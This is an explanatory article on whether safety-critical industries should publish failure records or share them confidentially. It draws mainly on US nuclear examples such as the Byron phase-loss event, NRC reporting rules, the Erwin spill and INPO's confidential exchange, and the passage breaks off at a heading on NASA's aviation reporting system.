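# Public disclosure versus secrecy of failure records in safety-critical industries

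## What a failure record is and who may read it

A failure record is a written account of an error, malfunction, near miss or accident, with whatever its writers know of the causes. It may be a line in a control-room log or a formal investigation report. Organisations that operate nuclear reactors, airliners or nuclear weapons all keep such records, but safety-critical industries differ on who may read them.

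Supporters of public disclosure think anyone should be able to read a failure record, or a usable account of it, so that outsiders can learn from it and judge the operator. Supporters of confidential sharing would pass records among operators, regulators and crews under a promise of protection, because people who fear blame keep quiet. Supporters of official secrecy would keep records inside the organisation or the state, because an enemy could exploit the weaknesses the records describe.

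### From a broken insulator to a changed design

On 30 January 2012, an insulator broke in the switchyard of Byron Station, a nuclear power plant in Illinois with two reactors, then run by Exelon. The switchyard connects the plant to the grid, which supplies three-phase current on three conductors, A, B and C. The break disconnected C.

In a bulletin to plant operators, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2012), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, reported that Unit 2 then shut down automatically from full power after its instruments detected low voltage at two of the four pumps that circulate cooling water. All four pumps then stopped. The protection system should have disconnected the plant from the faulty supply and started the emergency diesel generators, but it did neither. Each safety-related circuit had two relays, one measuring the voltage between A and B and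 the other between B and C. Both had to register a fault before the system would act, and with only C broken, the voltage between A and B was normal. Several safety pumps tripped on overload. After about eight minutes, the control-room operators turned a selector switch to read the other pairs of conductors, recognised the fault and opened the breakers by hand, which started the generators.

The operators noticed the fault, and the plant reported it to the NRC while the reactor was still cooling. Exelon then reviewed the relay scheme and found the flaw. The NRC described the event to other plants in a notice of 1 March 2012, and its inspection team reported on 27 March. Exelon filed Byron Station's *Licensee Event Report 2012-001-00* (2012) on 30 March. In July the NRC sent a bulletin to all 104 operating US power reactors, giving them 90 days to explain whether their own protection would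 detect a lost phase. One reply, Exelon's *Braidwood Station, Units 1 and 2, 90-Day Response to NRC Bulletin 2012-01*, uses the broken insulator at Byron as the starting point for examining Braidwood.

Fixing the problem took much longer than diagnosing it. NRC staff concluded from the replies that a lost phase could affect one or both sets of safety circuits at operating plants (NRC, 2023). In October 2013, operators agreed to install detection systems by the end of 2017, but they later moved the date to 2018 and then 2019. In trials, the new equipment gave false signals that would have cut off the power supply if operators had switched on the automatic function. In 2020 the NRC accepted an alarm followed by manual disconnection as an alternative, after calculating that automatic disconnection would not make the public substantially safer. Operators adopted this alternative at about 65 percent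 of operating reactors. The NRC closed the bulletin on 6 March 2023, eleven years after the insulator broke. Twelve reactors had shut permanently before their operators dealt with the problem.

The lesson spread less reliably abroad. A reactor at Forsmark in Sweden lost a phase on 30 May 2013, when the NRC's bulletin had been on a public website for ten months. Energiforsk's *Operational Events in Off-Site Power System* (2016) treats the Forsmark event as the reason work on detection began there. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency later recalled that participants at its 2014 workshop found that the fault had affected several plants around the world, but that there was little common understanding of how to detect it. International guidance came in 2016. Publication made the Byron record available to every operator in the world, but it did not ensure that they read it or acted on it.

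### Incident, near miss and precursor

An incident is an event that caused harm or could have caused it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), by two researchers at the think tank RAND, uses the same definition in its review of nine safety-critical industries. *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems* (Leape and Abookire, 2005), written for hospitals, also counts hazards, which are dangerous conditions such as a confusing drug label. Wei and Heim exclude hazards because no event has occurred yet. For example, Byron's relay scheme was a hazard until the insulator broke. Laws usually define incidents more narrowly, and their definitions determine what an operator has to report.

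A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either through luck or because someone intervened. Byron was a near miss. Near misses make up most of the available evidence. Wei and Heim cite one estimate of up to 300 for every event that does harm. Near misses are considered useful for prevention because they are believed to share underlying causes with real accidents, but Leape and Abookire describe this as an unproven assumption.

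A precursor is a smaller event that followed part of the path of a later accident, so in this sense people can identify one only after the accident. The NRC also identifies precursors without waiting for an accident, by calculating the risk of core damage. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) dates the NRC's precursor programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. For an event that starts a dangerous sequence, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any equipment failures that came with it. For equipment that was out of order, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while it was unavailable. The NRC set the threshold for a precursor at one in a million in both cases, though by 2025 it was using a plant-specific threshold for events that start a sequence.

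Before the event at Byron, three other US reactors, Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick and Nine Mile Point 1, had each lost a phase. In each case, no one noticed for several weeks because the affected circuits were not carrying the plant's normal load. Yet NRC staff told industry representatives that they had not known of the design weakness, or its importance for safety, until the Byron event.

### Readers and levels of access

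One event can leave several records, each for different readers. Staff at Byron wrote short internal reports on the day and a shift log that runs to 22 pages in the NRC's copy. These were for the plant itself, but they entered the NRC's document collection through a freedom-of-information request that the regulator answered in September 2012. The first notification went to the NRC, and the NRC's entry also lists contacts at the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The precursor analysis went to the plant's owner before the NRC made it public.

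Newspaper readers got much less detail. *Unusual event shuts down unit 2 at Byron Generating Station* (Shaw Local, 2012), published the same day, quoted an Exelon spokesman as saying, "All systems responded as designed." This was true of the relays, since the fault was in the design, but no other operator could have learned anything from the statement.

Other operators, who may also be competitors, often have the most practical use for a record. Leape and Abookire give the example of a hospital where someone connects an oxygen tube to an intravenous line. If the hospital keeps the finding to itself, it may only label its tubes. If an outside body can combine the report with similar ones, manufacturers may have to make oxygen and intravenous connectors that do not fit each other. The regulator needs the record to check compliance, and the public needs it to judge whether the plant and its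 regulator are doing their jobs. Even a largely public system withholds some information. The NRC, for example, told operators to mark any proprietary, sensitive or classified passages in their replies to the bulletin.

Who may read a report is a separate question from who knows which person or company made it. In an extended version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) call a report open when everyone who receives it can see who made it, confidential when only a few trusted recipients know, and anonymous when only the reporter knows. They treat "de-identified" as another word for anonymous, but the distinction is useful. The recipient of a de-identified report has removed names and revealing details from it, and analysts can telephone the reporter with questions before that happens. NASA's aviation reporting system works this way. With an anonymous report, follow-up is difficult or impossible.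 De-identification also allows a report's content to be made public while the reporter's identity stays confidential.

### Learning and accountability

Safety learning means changing equipment, procedures or training because of a past event, whether at one's own organisation or another. Accountability means holding an organisation or person answerable for a failure through penalties, lawsuits or public judgement. The same record can serve both purposes, but the prospect of being held accountable may stop people from writing it.

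Wei and Heim find that systems serving both purposes are rare, because the two tend to require opposite design choices. In their example of a voluntary scheme, those responsible for a failure report directly to a regulator, but few will do so if a report can bring a fine. Leape and Abookire describe a similar problem in health care, where hospitals often saw mandatory reporting as "all risk and no gain" and accountability systems received relatively few reports.

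The finding has limits. Wei and Heim take it from earlier literature, and their own classification assigns each system a single goal, so it could not have revealed a system with mixed goals. Leape and Abookire think a balance is possible if the agency investigates and shares what it finds. Wei and Heim class the NRC's mandatory reports, for example, as an accountability system, yet the Byron event led to changes at reactors across the country. But a reactor that trips from full power is hard to hide. The threat of punishment probably does the most damage when only the people involved know that anything happened, as with many near misses.

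Purpose is the first of seven dimensions that Wei and Heim use to describe a reporting system. They designed the scheme for AI incidents, for which several governments now have reporting laws, but it fits older industries just as well.

| Dimension | Options | Byron's report to the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Accountability, in Wei and Heim's classification |
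| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Company to regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk materialised | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Near miss |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open |
| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Public disclosure and regulatory action |

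### A three-factor model

A simple model makes it easier to compare public and confidential systems:

*lessons applied = share of events reported × share of those reports that reach people who need them × share acted on*

As an invented example, suppose that under a public system people report only 30 percent of events, 90 percent of the reports reach those who need them, and the recipients act on 60 percent of those. Then about 16 percent of events lead to a change (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6). Suppose that a confidential system collects 70 percent of events, but only half the reports reach the right people, who act on half of those. Then about 18 percent of events lead to a change (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5), slightly more than under the public system.

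Because the factors are multiplied together, a relative change of about 8 percent in any one of them could reverse the confidential system's lead. If people reported 33 percent of events to the public system instead of 30 percent, its result would rise to 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the confidential system before rounding.

| Factor (invented numbers) | Public system | Public system leads if this rises above | Confidential system | Public system leads if this falls below |
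|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of events reported | 0.30 | 0.324 | 0.70 | 0.648 |
| Share reaching those who need them | 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.50 | 0.463 |
| Share acted on | 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.50 | 0.463 |

Two people who want the same thing from a reporting system may therefore back different designs because they expect different reporting rates. Measurement can narrow that disagreement. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft enter the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. They also cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court, though this is stated intention, not a count of reports. The share of reports acted on is harder to measure. At Byron's sister plants, for example, someone would have to decide whether an alarm counts as action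 when the original plan was automatic disconnection.

The model is crude in other ways. It gives a trivial event the same weight as a near-disaster and leaves out delay, which was eleven years at Byron. It treats the factors as independent, although publicity may both discourage reporting and push operators to act on the reports that do arrive. It also leaves out any deterrent effect of accountability and any harm a hostile reader could do with a published record, and the case for secrecy depends on how large that harm is.

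## The case for publishing failure records in civil nuclear power

People who want nuclear failure records published expect the lessons to reach more of those who need them, and operators to be more likely to act on problems that outsiders can read about. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a US advocacy group, made this case for many years through David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who worked in the industry before directing the group's nuclear safety project. Lochbaum focused much of his attention on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A regulator can tolerate a fault for too long, and outsiders can object only if they can read the same records. Academic risk analysts also need a long list of past failures to estimate how often reactors fail. Supporters also argue that companies have more to lose from neglect when neighbours, investors and courts can find the record, and that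 people have better reason to trust a plant whose failures they can look up.

### The telephone call

Operators of US reactors normally report a serious event to the NRC twice, by telephone within hours and in writing within 60 days. The NRC introduced the telephone report in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, in *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*. Plants call on a dedicated line to an operations centre, where a duty officer is available 24 hours a day. According to NRC training material, the reports are meant to help the emergency response and feed operating experience back to plants.

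How quickly a plant must call depends on what happened. The table summarizes the triggers in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the government's online text of the rule, as of July 2026. Technical specifications are the operating limits attached to a plant's licence.

| Deadline | Events that require a call |
|---|---|
| Right after the plant alerts state or local agencies, and within one hour | Declaration of any emergency class |
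| One hour | A permitted departure from the technical specifications in an emergency |
| Four hours | A shutdown that the technical specifications require; an emergency cooling discharge into the reactor; an unplanned trip of a running reactor; an event for which the plant plans a news release or notifies another government agency |
| Eight hours | Serious degradation of the plant; an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety; activation of other safety systems, such as emergency diesel generators; a condition that could have prevented a safety function; transport of a contaminated person to hospital; major loss of emergency communications or assessment capability |

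A plant need not report a single failed component as a threat to a safety function if a working duplicate in the same system could have done the job. The rule also exempts non-emergency events that took place more than three years before anyone discovered them. While an event continues, however, the plant must keep calling to report any worsening of conditions, the results of its assessments and anything about the plant's behaviour that its staff do not understand.

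The NRC usually posts a plant's notification on its website by the next business day, according to its *Proposed Rule* (2024), a staff paper on changing the notification requirements. The public may see this first account before the plant knows the cause. Operators of plants licensed under Part 53, the NRC's new framework for advanced reactors, have a similar duty to notify the agency under eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*.

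### The written report

The Licensee Event Report is the fuller account. The NRC established its present form in *Licensee Event Report System* (1983). Operators originally had 30 days to file one. *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) extended the deadline to 60 days and cut reports of events with little or no safety significance.

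The written report has many of the same triggers as the telephone call, but it covers more events. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* also lists operation that the technical specifications prohibit, fires and natural hazards that threaten the plant, and airborne releases above 20 times the concentration limit when averaged over an hour. Another trigger is a single cause that disables two independent channels of a safety system. Such failures matter because engineers install duplicate channels on the assumption that they will not fail together.

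The rule requires an account that someone who knows commercial reactors, but not the plant in question, can follow. After an insulator broke at Byron, the plant declared an "unusual event", the lowest emergency class, so it had to report by phone within an hour. Without the declaration, it would have had four hours to report the trip from full power. Exelon filed the written report on the sixtieth day, the last one allowed. The report's number, 2012-001-00, identifies the original version of the plant's first report that year.

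Exelon had to describe the plant's condition before the event and give the times of the main occurrences and the make and model of each failed component. It also had to explain how staff discovered each failure (at Byron, by turning the selector switch) and which safety systems started automatically or by hand. An operator must discuss the causes of any human error, assess what the event meant for safety, and describe the corrective actions it plans. The report ends with a contact employee's name and telephone number. The safety assessment was probably the most valuable part for other plants, because insulators break from time to time but this event revealed a problem with the relay scheme.

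The reporting rule requires an operator to mention earlier similar events that it knows of, but only those at the same plant. When Exelon reported the Byron event, the rule did not require it to say that three other US reactors had already lost a phase. Someone had to make that connection by comparing reports from different plants, which is a practical reason to put the reports where many people can search them.

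The NRC publishes licensee event reports in its online reading room, and its *Event Report Guidelines* lists them among the agency's public records, alongside inspection reports, bulletins and correspondence with operators. Because the company writes the event report, it matters that readers can compare its account with the regulator's. The NRC's public list *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance* states that the agency has not verified that the events on it involve a defect in the legal sense. One entry, from FitzPatrick in 2024, concerns a trip in equipment that monitors power to the reactor protection system, and other plants have no duty to act on the report.

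### The INES scale

Few people will read a Licensee Event Report, and the general public usually sees an event summarized as a number. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) in 1990 so that officials could say quickly how serious an event was. Level 0 covers deviations without safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. The designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

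Officials in the country concerned rate an event in three areas: harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radioactive material inside the facility, and loss of defence in depth, the layers of protection that should keep one failure from becoming an accident. The event's overall rating is the highest of the three.

The rating therefore doesn't show which area produced it. Level 2 can mean that a worker received more radiation than the annual limit, or that safety equipment failed badly but nobody received any dose. A radiation protection manager needs to know about the overexposure, while a designer needs to know about the equipment failure. The rating also doesn't give the cause, and without it other operators can't tell what to fix.

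It also stops distinguishing at the top. Chernobyl and Fukushima both have level 7, although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactivity. The geophysicist David Smythe proposed a continuous alternative in 2011, calculated from the release to the atmosphere:

*M = log₁₀(20R)*

Here *R* is the release in terabecquerels, converted to the equivalent amount of iodine-131. A release of 5.2 million terabecquerels, a common estimate for Chernobyl, gives a magnitude of 8.0. A release one-tenth that size gives 7.0, but both would be level 7 on INES. Smythe's formula has the opposite weakness, as it does not capture near misses such as Byron, which released no significant radioactivity.

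Early ratings can also be badly wrong. Japanese authorities first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after it began.

### What outsiders have done with the records

Lochbaum used the NRC's files to review the agency. For *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2010*, published by UCS in 2011, he went through the reports of special inspections, which the NRC orders when an event appears to have substantially raised the risk of core damage. He counted 14 near misses in 2010 and described what had gone wrong in each. He also identified cases in which NRC staff had caught a problem early and others in which they had let one continue. The review could show how well the agency handled events it took seriously, but it could show little about those the agency had underrated, because they would not have led to a special inspection.

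In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette estimated how often costly nuclear accidents happen worldwide. Regulators usually calculate accident risk by combining the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and operators. Wheatley and colleagues instead assembled 175 actual events with a known cost, about twice as many as the best earlier collection, and fitted statistical models to their frequency and size.

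Since Chernobyl, they found, events costing more than $20 million (in 2013 dollars) have occurred at a rate of about 0.003 per reactor per year. For a world fleet of 400 reactors this means 1.2 a year. The rate had fallen since the 1970s, which is good news for the industry. The costs are more worrying. For large events since Three Mile Island, the probability that a cost *X* exceeds some amount *x* falls roughly as

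*P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)*, with *α* between 0.5 and 0.6.

An accident costing more than ten times a given amount is then still between a quarter and a third as likely as one costing more than that amount. When *α* is below 1, the formula gives an infinite average loss unless something caps the largest loss, so a few disasters dominate the total. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events. The models gave a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

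That range depends heavily on a few extreme events. The calculation also leaves out any improvement after Fukushima, because too little time had passed to measure it. Costs are hard to compare across countries and decades, and a database of known accidents will miss undisclosed ones. Still, the result is a useful check on the bottom-up calculations, which can leave out failures that engineers have not thought of.

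The group complained that the IAEA publishes no complete history of INES ratings, so researchers have to assemble one from regulators' documents, academic work and news reports. They also found the ratings inconsistent with measured damage. In an early version of the paper, from 2015, they calculated that Fukushima would need a rating of 10 or 11 to match its damage, on a scale that ends at 7.

Researchers at ETH Zurich, where Wheatley and Sornette worked, later built a larger collection, which Ali Ayoub and colleagues described in *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* (2021). It holds more than 1,250 safety-significant events at nuclear power plants, classified by features such as their contributing factors, and includes many precursors that a cost threshold of $20 million would exclude. The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency run an international system for exchanging reports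 of such events, but they restrict access to it, so independent researchers depend on countries that publish their own.

### Withholding and the Erwin spill

Even the NRC does not publish everything. Companies can ask it to withhold trade secrets, and it withholds details that would help an attacker, such as how a guard force is arranged. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it took its website offline and restored it in stages. In October 2004 it closed its online document library for another security review. It often releases an edited version of a sensitive document. For example, one employee's formal dissent from the 2024 proposal on event reporting exists in public, nonpublic and security-related versions.

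A spill in Tennessee showed how much could be withheld. Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors from highly enriched uranium. On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of uranium solution leaked from a transfer line into an enclosed workstation and onto the floor. If enough had collected in a space of the wrong shape, such as a nearby elevator pit, it could have started a chain reaction. The NRC later concluded that this could have killed a worker. Nobody was hurt, but the process stayed shut down for months.

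Fuel plants have separate reporting rules, including one that requires a written follow-up within 60 days of the first report, according to FindLaw's *Additional reporting requirements*. The NRC knew about the spill at the Erwin fuel plant and investigated it, but since 2004 it had marked all documents about the plant "official use only" at the request of the government's naval reactors office. The public first learned of the spill 13 months later, from the NRC's annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences. In the meantime, the NRC had changed the plant's licence conditions by an order that gave affected people 20 days to request a hearing. It had marked that order "official use only" too, so the public could not know about the right to a hearing.

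Members of Congress protested. In 2007 the NRC dropped the blanket policy, began reviewing the withheld documents for release, published the order and offered a new chance to request a hearing. These changes affected what the agency would publish, while the plant's duty to report did not change. The annual report that revealed the spill still exists. When the NRC (2025) revised its criteria for abnormal occurrences in August 2025, it limited the changes to medical events.

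The Erwin spill supports the claim that outsiders cannot hold a regulator to account without access to failure records. It gives less support to the claim that secrecy makes plants more dangerous, because the NRC acted on the spill while the public did not know about it.

### Alarm, defensive writing and sabotage

Publishing accounts of minor faults within a day, before anyone understands them, may frighten people needlessly. Supporters reply that routine publication gives readers a sense of proportion, and that news of a concealed event is worse than news of the event alone. Erwin's neighbours learned of the spill and its concealment at the same time. The NRC has treated public worry as a reason to collect reports. Its 2000 rule cut some reports but kept those that might call for action because of "heightened public concern".

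The effect of publication on how reports are written is a stronger objection. A company that expects lawyers and journalists to read its report has a reason to word it carefully and say little about management. The rule requires causes only "if known", which leaves some room for this, but less than in an ordinary press statement, because the report must give times, failed parts and the causes of human errors, and the NRC can order a supplement. Inspectors may also write their own account, as they did at Byron three days before Exelon filed. None of this ensures candour about near misses that only a few employees know of, which is partly why the US industry runs a confidential exchange through its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

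Sabotage is a more serious concern than supporters of publication sometimes admit. From July 2012 anyone could read about the weakness exposed at Byron, which many plants took years to correct. There is no public sign that an attacker tried to exploit it. The NRC could have warned the operators of all 104 US reactors in confidence, so the usual reply, that operators cannot correct a weakness they have not heard of, does not justify putting the technical detail on a website. The argument for doing so rests on other readers, including foreign operators, researchers and residents, and Forsmark shows that such readers may not use the information. A sensible compromise, which the NRC broadly follows, is to publish the cause and the remedy but withhold site-specific layouts.

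### Proposed cuts to prompt reporting

As of July 2026, the US notification rule had not changed since March 2023, and the written-report rule had not changed since 2007. But the NRC has been preparing to cut the telephone notifications.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned in August 2018 for an end to all of them except those for declared emergencies. In June 2024 NRC staff proposed something narrower. They would keep the call for an unplanned trip of a running reactor, so Byron would still have had to report. They would drop six other triggers:

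| Trigger the staff would drop | Matching trigger for a written report? |
|---|---|
| Emergency cooling discharge | Yes |
| Activation of other safety systems | Yes |
| Condition that could have prevented a safety function | Yes |
| News release or notice to another agency | No |
| Contaminated person taken to hospital | No |
| Major loss of emergency communications or assessment capability | No |

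The staff paper put the proposed rule's net benefit, set out in NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, at about $3.7 million over the life of the rule with a 7 percent discount rate. The staff accepted that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later, but argued that written reports and ordinary inspections would keep the agency sufficiently informed. For the first three triggers, the public might wait 60 days for reports of events it can now read about the next business day. The written-report rule doesn't cover the other three triggers, so unless an event of those kinds met another trigger, the agency would depend mainly on its inspectors to notice and record it.

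One NRC employee refused to concur, objecting that the cut went against the agency's principle of openness and would shift work from companies to the inspectors stationed at plants. Another suggested keeping most of the reports and giving operators more time to make them. This seems a reasonable answer to complaints about the reporting burden, because the public would only have to wait somewhat longer for the information.

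By February 2026 the NRC had merged the plan into a much larger package of reactor rules under Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to overhaul its regulations (NRC, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026). The proposal was scheduled for May and the final rule for 23 November, but the NRC did not unveil the proposal until 11 September (Goldberg, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, 2026). It would update non-emergency reporting and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The public had 30 days to comment, half what staff had planned for the separate rule in 2024.

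Other proposals from 2026 go beyond ordinary reactor events. One would reduce some reporting and extend some deadlines for nuclear materials facilities, Power Magazine reported. Another covers the handling of security information and the notification of security events, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules*.

The NRC is also reducing the inspections that its staff had counted on to make up for fewer calls. The law firm Morgan Lewis estimates that this year's revisions reduce safety inspection resources by about 38 percent.

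## The case for confidential sharing among operators, regulators and crews

If a pilot misunderstands an altitude clearance but lands safely, only the crew may ever know. Supporters of confidential sharing want people in the crew's position to tell someone they trust, who can pass the lesson to others who could make the same mistake.

Confidential sharing takes two different forms in the US. Nuclear companies exchange reports through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which keeps them from the public. Pilots and other aviation workers report to NASA, which hides their identities but publishes some of their accounts.

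### How INPO works

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 in response to the Three Mile Island accident. The presidential commission on the accident had concluded that complying with regulations was not enough, and it urged the industry to set and police its own standards. Every company that operates a US nuclear power plant belongs to INPO. INPO cannot issue regulations or fines. It works through peer pressure and shared experience, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

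INPO sends a team to evaluate each plant, about every 17 months at the time of GAO's review. The team compares the plant with performance objectives that are broader and more demanding than the NRC's minimum, and the company decides how to meet them. INPO gives the evaluation report, which concentrates on shortcomings, to member companies and one insurer. The NRC's inspectors at each plant must read the report, but NRC policy forbids them to keep it, copy it or base regulatory action on it.

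INPO shares reports of individual events through a separate programme, the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network. INPO staff review events across the industry, partly by asking plant employees for candid comments. When an event could happen elsewhere, they send the other plants an account of it.

One such event took place in June 1989 at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, where poor drainage led to an electrical ground fault. While trying to find and clear the fault, a maintenance crew connected a jumper cable in the wrong place. Two pumps that circulate water through the reactor lost power, and the operators shut the reactor down. In September INPO told other plants about the event, which it traced to a lack of preventive maintenance.

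### Hostages of each other

Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, nuclear executives believed that another serious accident at any US plant could turn the public against all of them and bring costly new rules. A well-run company's investment therefore depended on the worst-run plant in the country, which it did not control. This gave companies a reason to worry about each other's maintenance and to share their own mistakes. Sharing also carried fairly little competitive risk, because most electric utilities then had regional monopolies.

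INPO puts much of its pressure on chief executives. It rates each plant and discusses the ratings at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly rated company sits among peers who may suffer for that company's failings. A bad rating can also cost the company money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers member companies for property damage and the cost of replacement power, receives the evaluations and considers plant ratings when it sets premiums. At the time of GAO's inquiry, the companies that insured plants against liability to the public did not receive the evaluations.

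Peer pressure can be slow. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, helped to change the leadership of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, by sending its directors a damning assessment. The company's two top executives left within months. Rees himself thought INPO's influence depended on having the NRC in the background.

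### WANO and the international reporting system

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the world's nuclear operators applied the same reasoning across borders, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Its members send experts to review each other's plants, exchange reports of events, and keep both the reviews and the reports confidential.

Most of this material concerns events the public has never heard of. Blandford and May point out in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* that the lessons of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were worked out in public, under media scrutiny. Smaller events received much less attention, although some taught the industry a great deal.

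Governments have their own restricted exchange for events at nuclear power plants, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency run. Wei and Heim note that the IAEA has separate systems for research reactors and fuel cycle facilities. The two agencies publish periodic summaries of the events and their lessons, which can alert an outsider to a recurring type of failure. But nobody can use the summaries to check an operator's account or count the failures independently.

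### Critical Mass and the candour argument

INPO gives the NRC its event reports on condition that the agency does not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The NRC refused, citing Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, and the group sued. The D.C. Circuit decided the case in 1992 in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

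Under an earlier precedent from 1974, a court would treat commercial information as confidential if disclosure was likely to make such information harder for the government to obtain in future or to substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC relied on the first ground, arguing that INPO's analysts needed frank comments from plant employees, who would say less if they expected their comments to be published. The US armed forces protect testimony to their accident investigators for a similar reason.

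The court initially found gaps in this argument. In 1987 a three-judge panel pointed out that the NRC could order the plants to hand over the reports, so it would not lose them altogether. The remaining question was whether the reports would become less useful. In 1991 the court asked for testimony from working-level employees on how much confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO.

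The full court then set aside the 1991 decision and resolved the case without that testimony. It ruled, by seven votes to four, that commercial information given to the government voluntarily is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The majority called it "a matter of common sense" that breaking a confidence would put future cooperation at risk. That may well be right, but the court assumed the effect without measuring it, and this is the leading American ruling for the candour argument.

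Critical Mass also alleged that the NRC had planned much wider mandatory reporting, then dropped the plan when INPO offered to run a voluntary system and give the agency access. If so, the public had lost records it could have read. The majority replied that the Freedom of Information Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court a year later, wrote the dissent. She objected that companies could now make a whole category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, without a judge reviewing whether the custom was reasonable. She thought the reports mattered to the public because they would show how well the NRC responded to known hazards. The NRC had also conceded that it had ample power to compel their production.

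The ruling left the older test in force for information that companies had to submit, so much depended on what counted as voluntary. In *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993), the Department of Justice advised agencies to check whether they had actually required the submission. A document was not "required" just because an agency had an unused power to demand it, but it could be if submitting it was an informal condition of doing business with the government. On that reading, most commercial information in government files still had to meet the older, stricter test.

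The Supreme Court removed much of the distinction in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much individual shops received from the federal food stamp programme. The Court held that an agency need not show substantial competitive harm to withhold such figures. Commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will do the same. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is necessary.

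INPO's reports would very probably pass this test as well. The change matters more for reports that companies must file, because these no longer face a stricter standard than voluntary ones. Licensee Event Reports remain public because the NRC publishes them. But if a government designs a new mandatory system and promises companies confidentiality, a court is now more likely to uphold that promise. Agencies must still foresee some harm from disclosure before they withhold a record, under a separate requirement added to the Act in 2016.

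### The notices the NRC did not send

The disadvantages of confidentiality for outsiders are easier to document than its effect on candour. When an event at one plant could matter to others, the NRC may send the industry a public information notice. Under a 1988 revision of its agreement with INPO, the NRC first checks whether INPO has already circulated a report on the subject.

GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a notice because INPO had already warned the plants. In one case, NRC staff had drafted a notice about the Brunswick event but dropped it when they learned of INPO's report. Another case, in 1990, concerned relief valves with wrongly set nozzles at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system.

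The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so it withheld roughly one in sixteen of those it might otherwise have sent. The plants still received the warnings, and GAO acknowledged that the public could find many of the underlying facts in Licensee Event Reports. But the public lost the regulator's judgement that a fault at one plant might exist at others. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had already covered the same problems.

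GAO also looked for signs that the NRC was relying on INPO to do its inspecting. It found none in 1990 and 1991, but the NRC had done so earlier. The NRC used to send teams of experienced inspectors to examine how plants were managed. It cut these inspections from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year in 1982 because INPO was making similar evaluations, which NRC staff thought were more comprehensive. Even so, the change replaced some of the NRC's own inspections with evaluations whose results the public could not see.

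INPO officials told GAO that wider distribution of their reports would make companies less cooperative and employees less open. They also expected a company facing public criticism to become defensive and aim only for the legal minimum instead of INPO's higher standards. This is a plausible account of how managers behave, but GAO did not test it, and it came from the organisation with the most to lose from disclosure.

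### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

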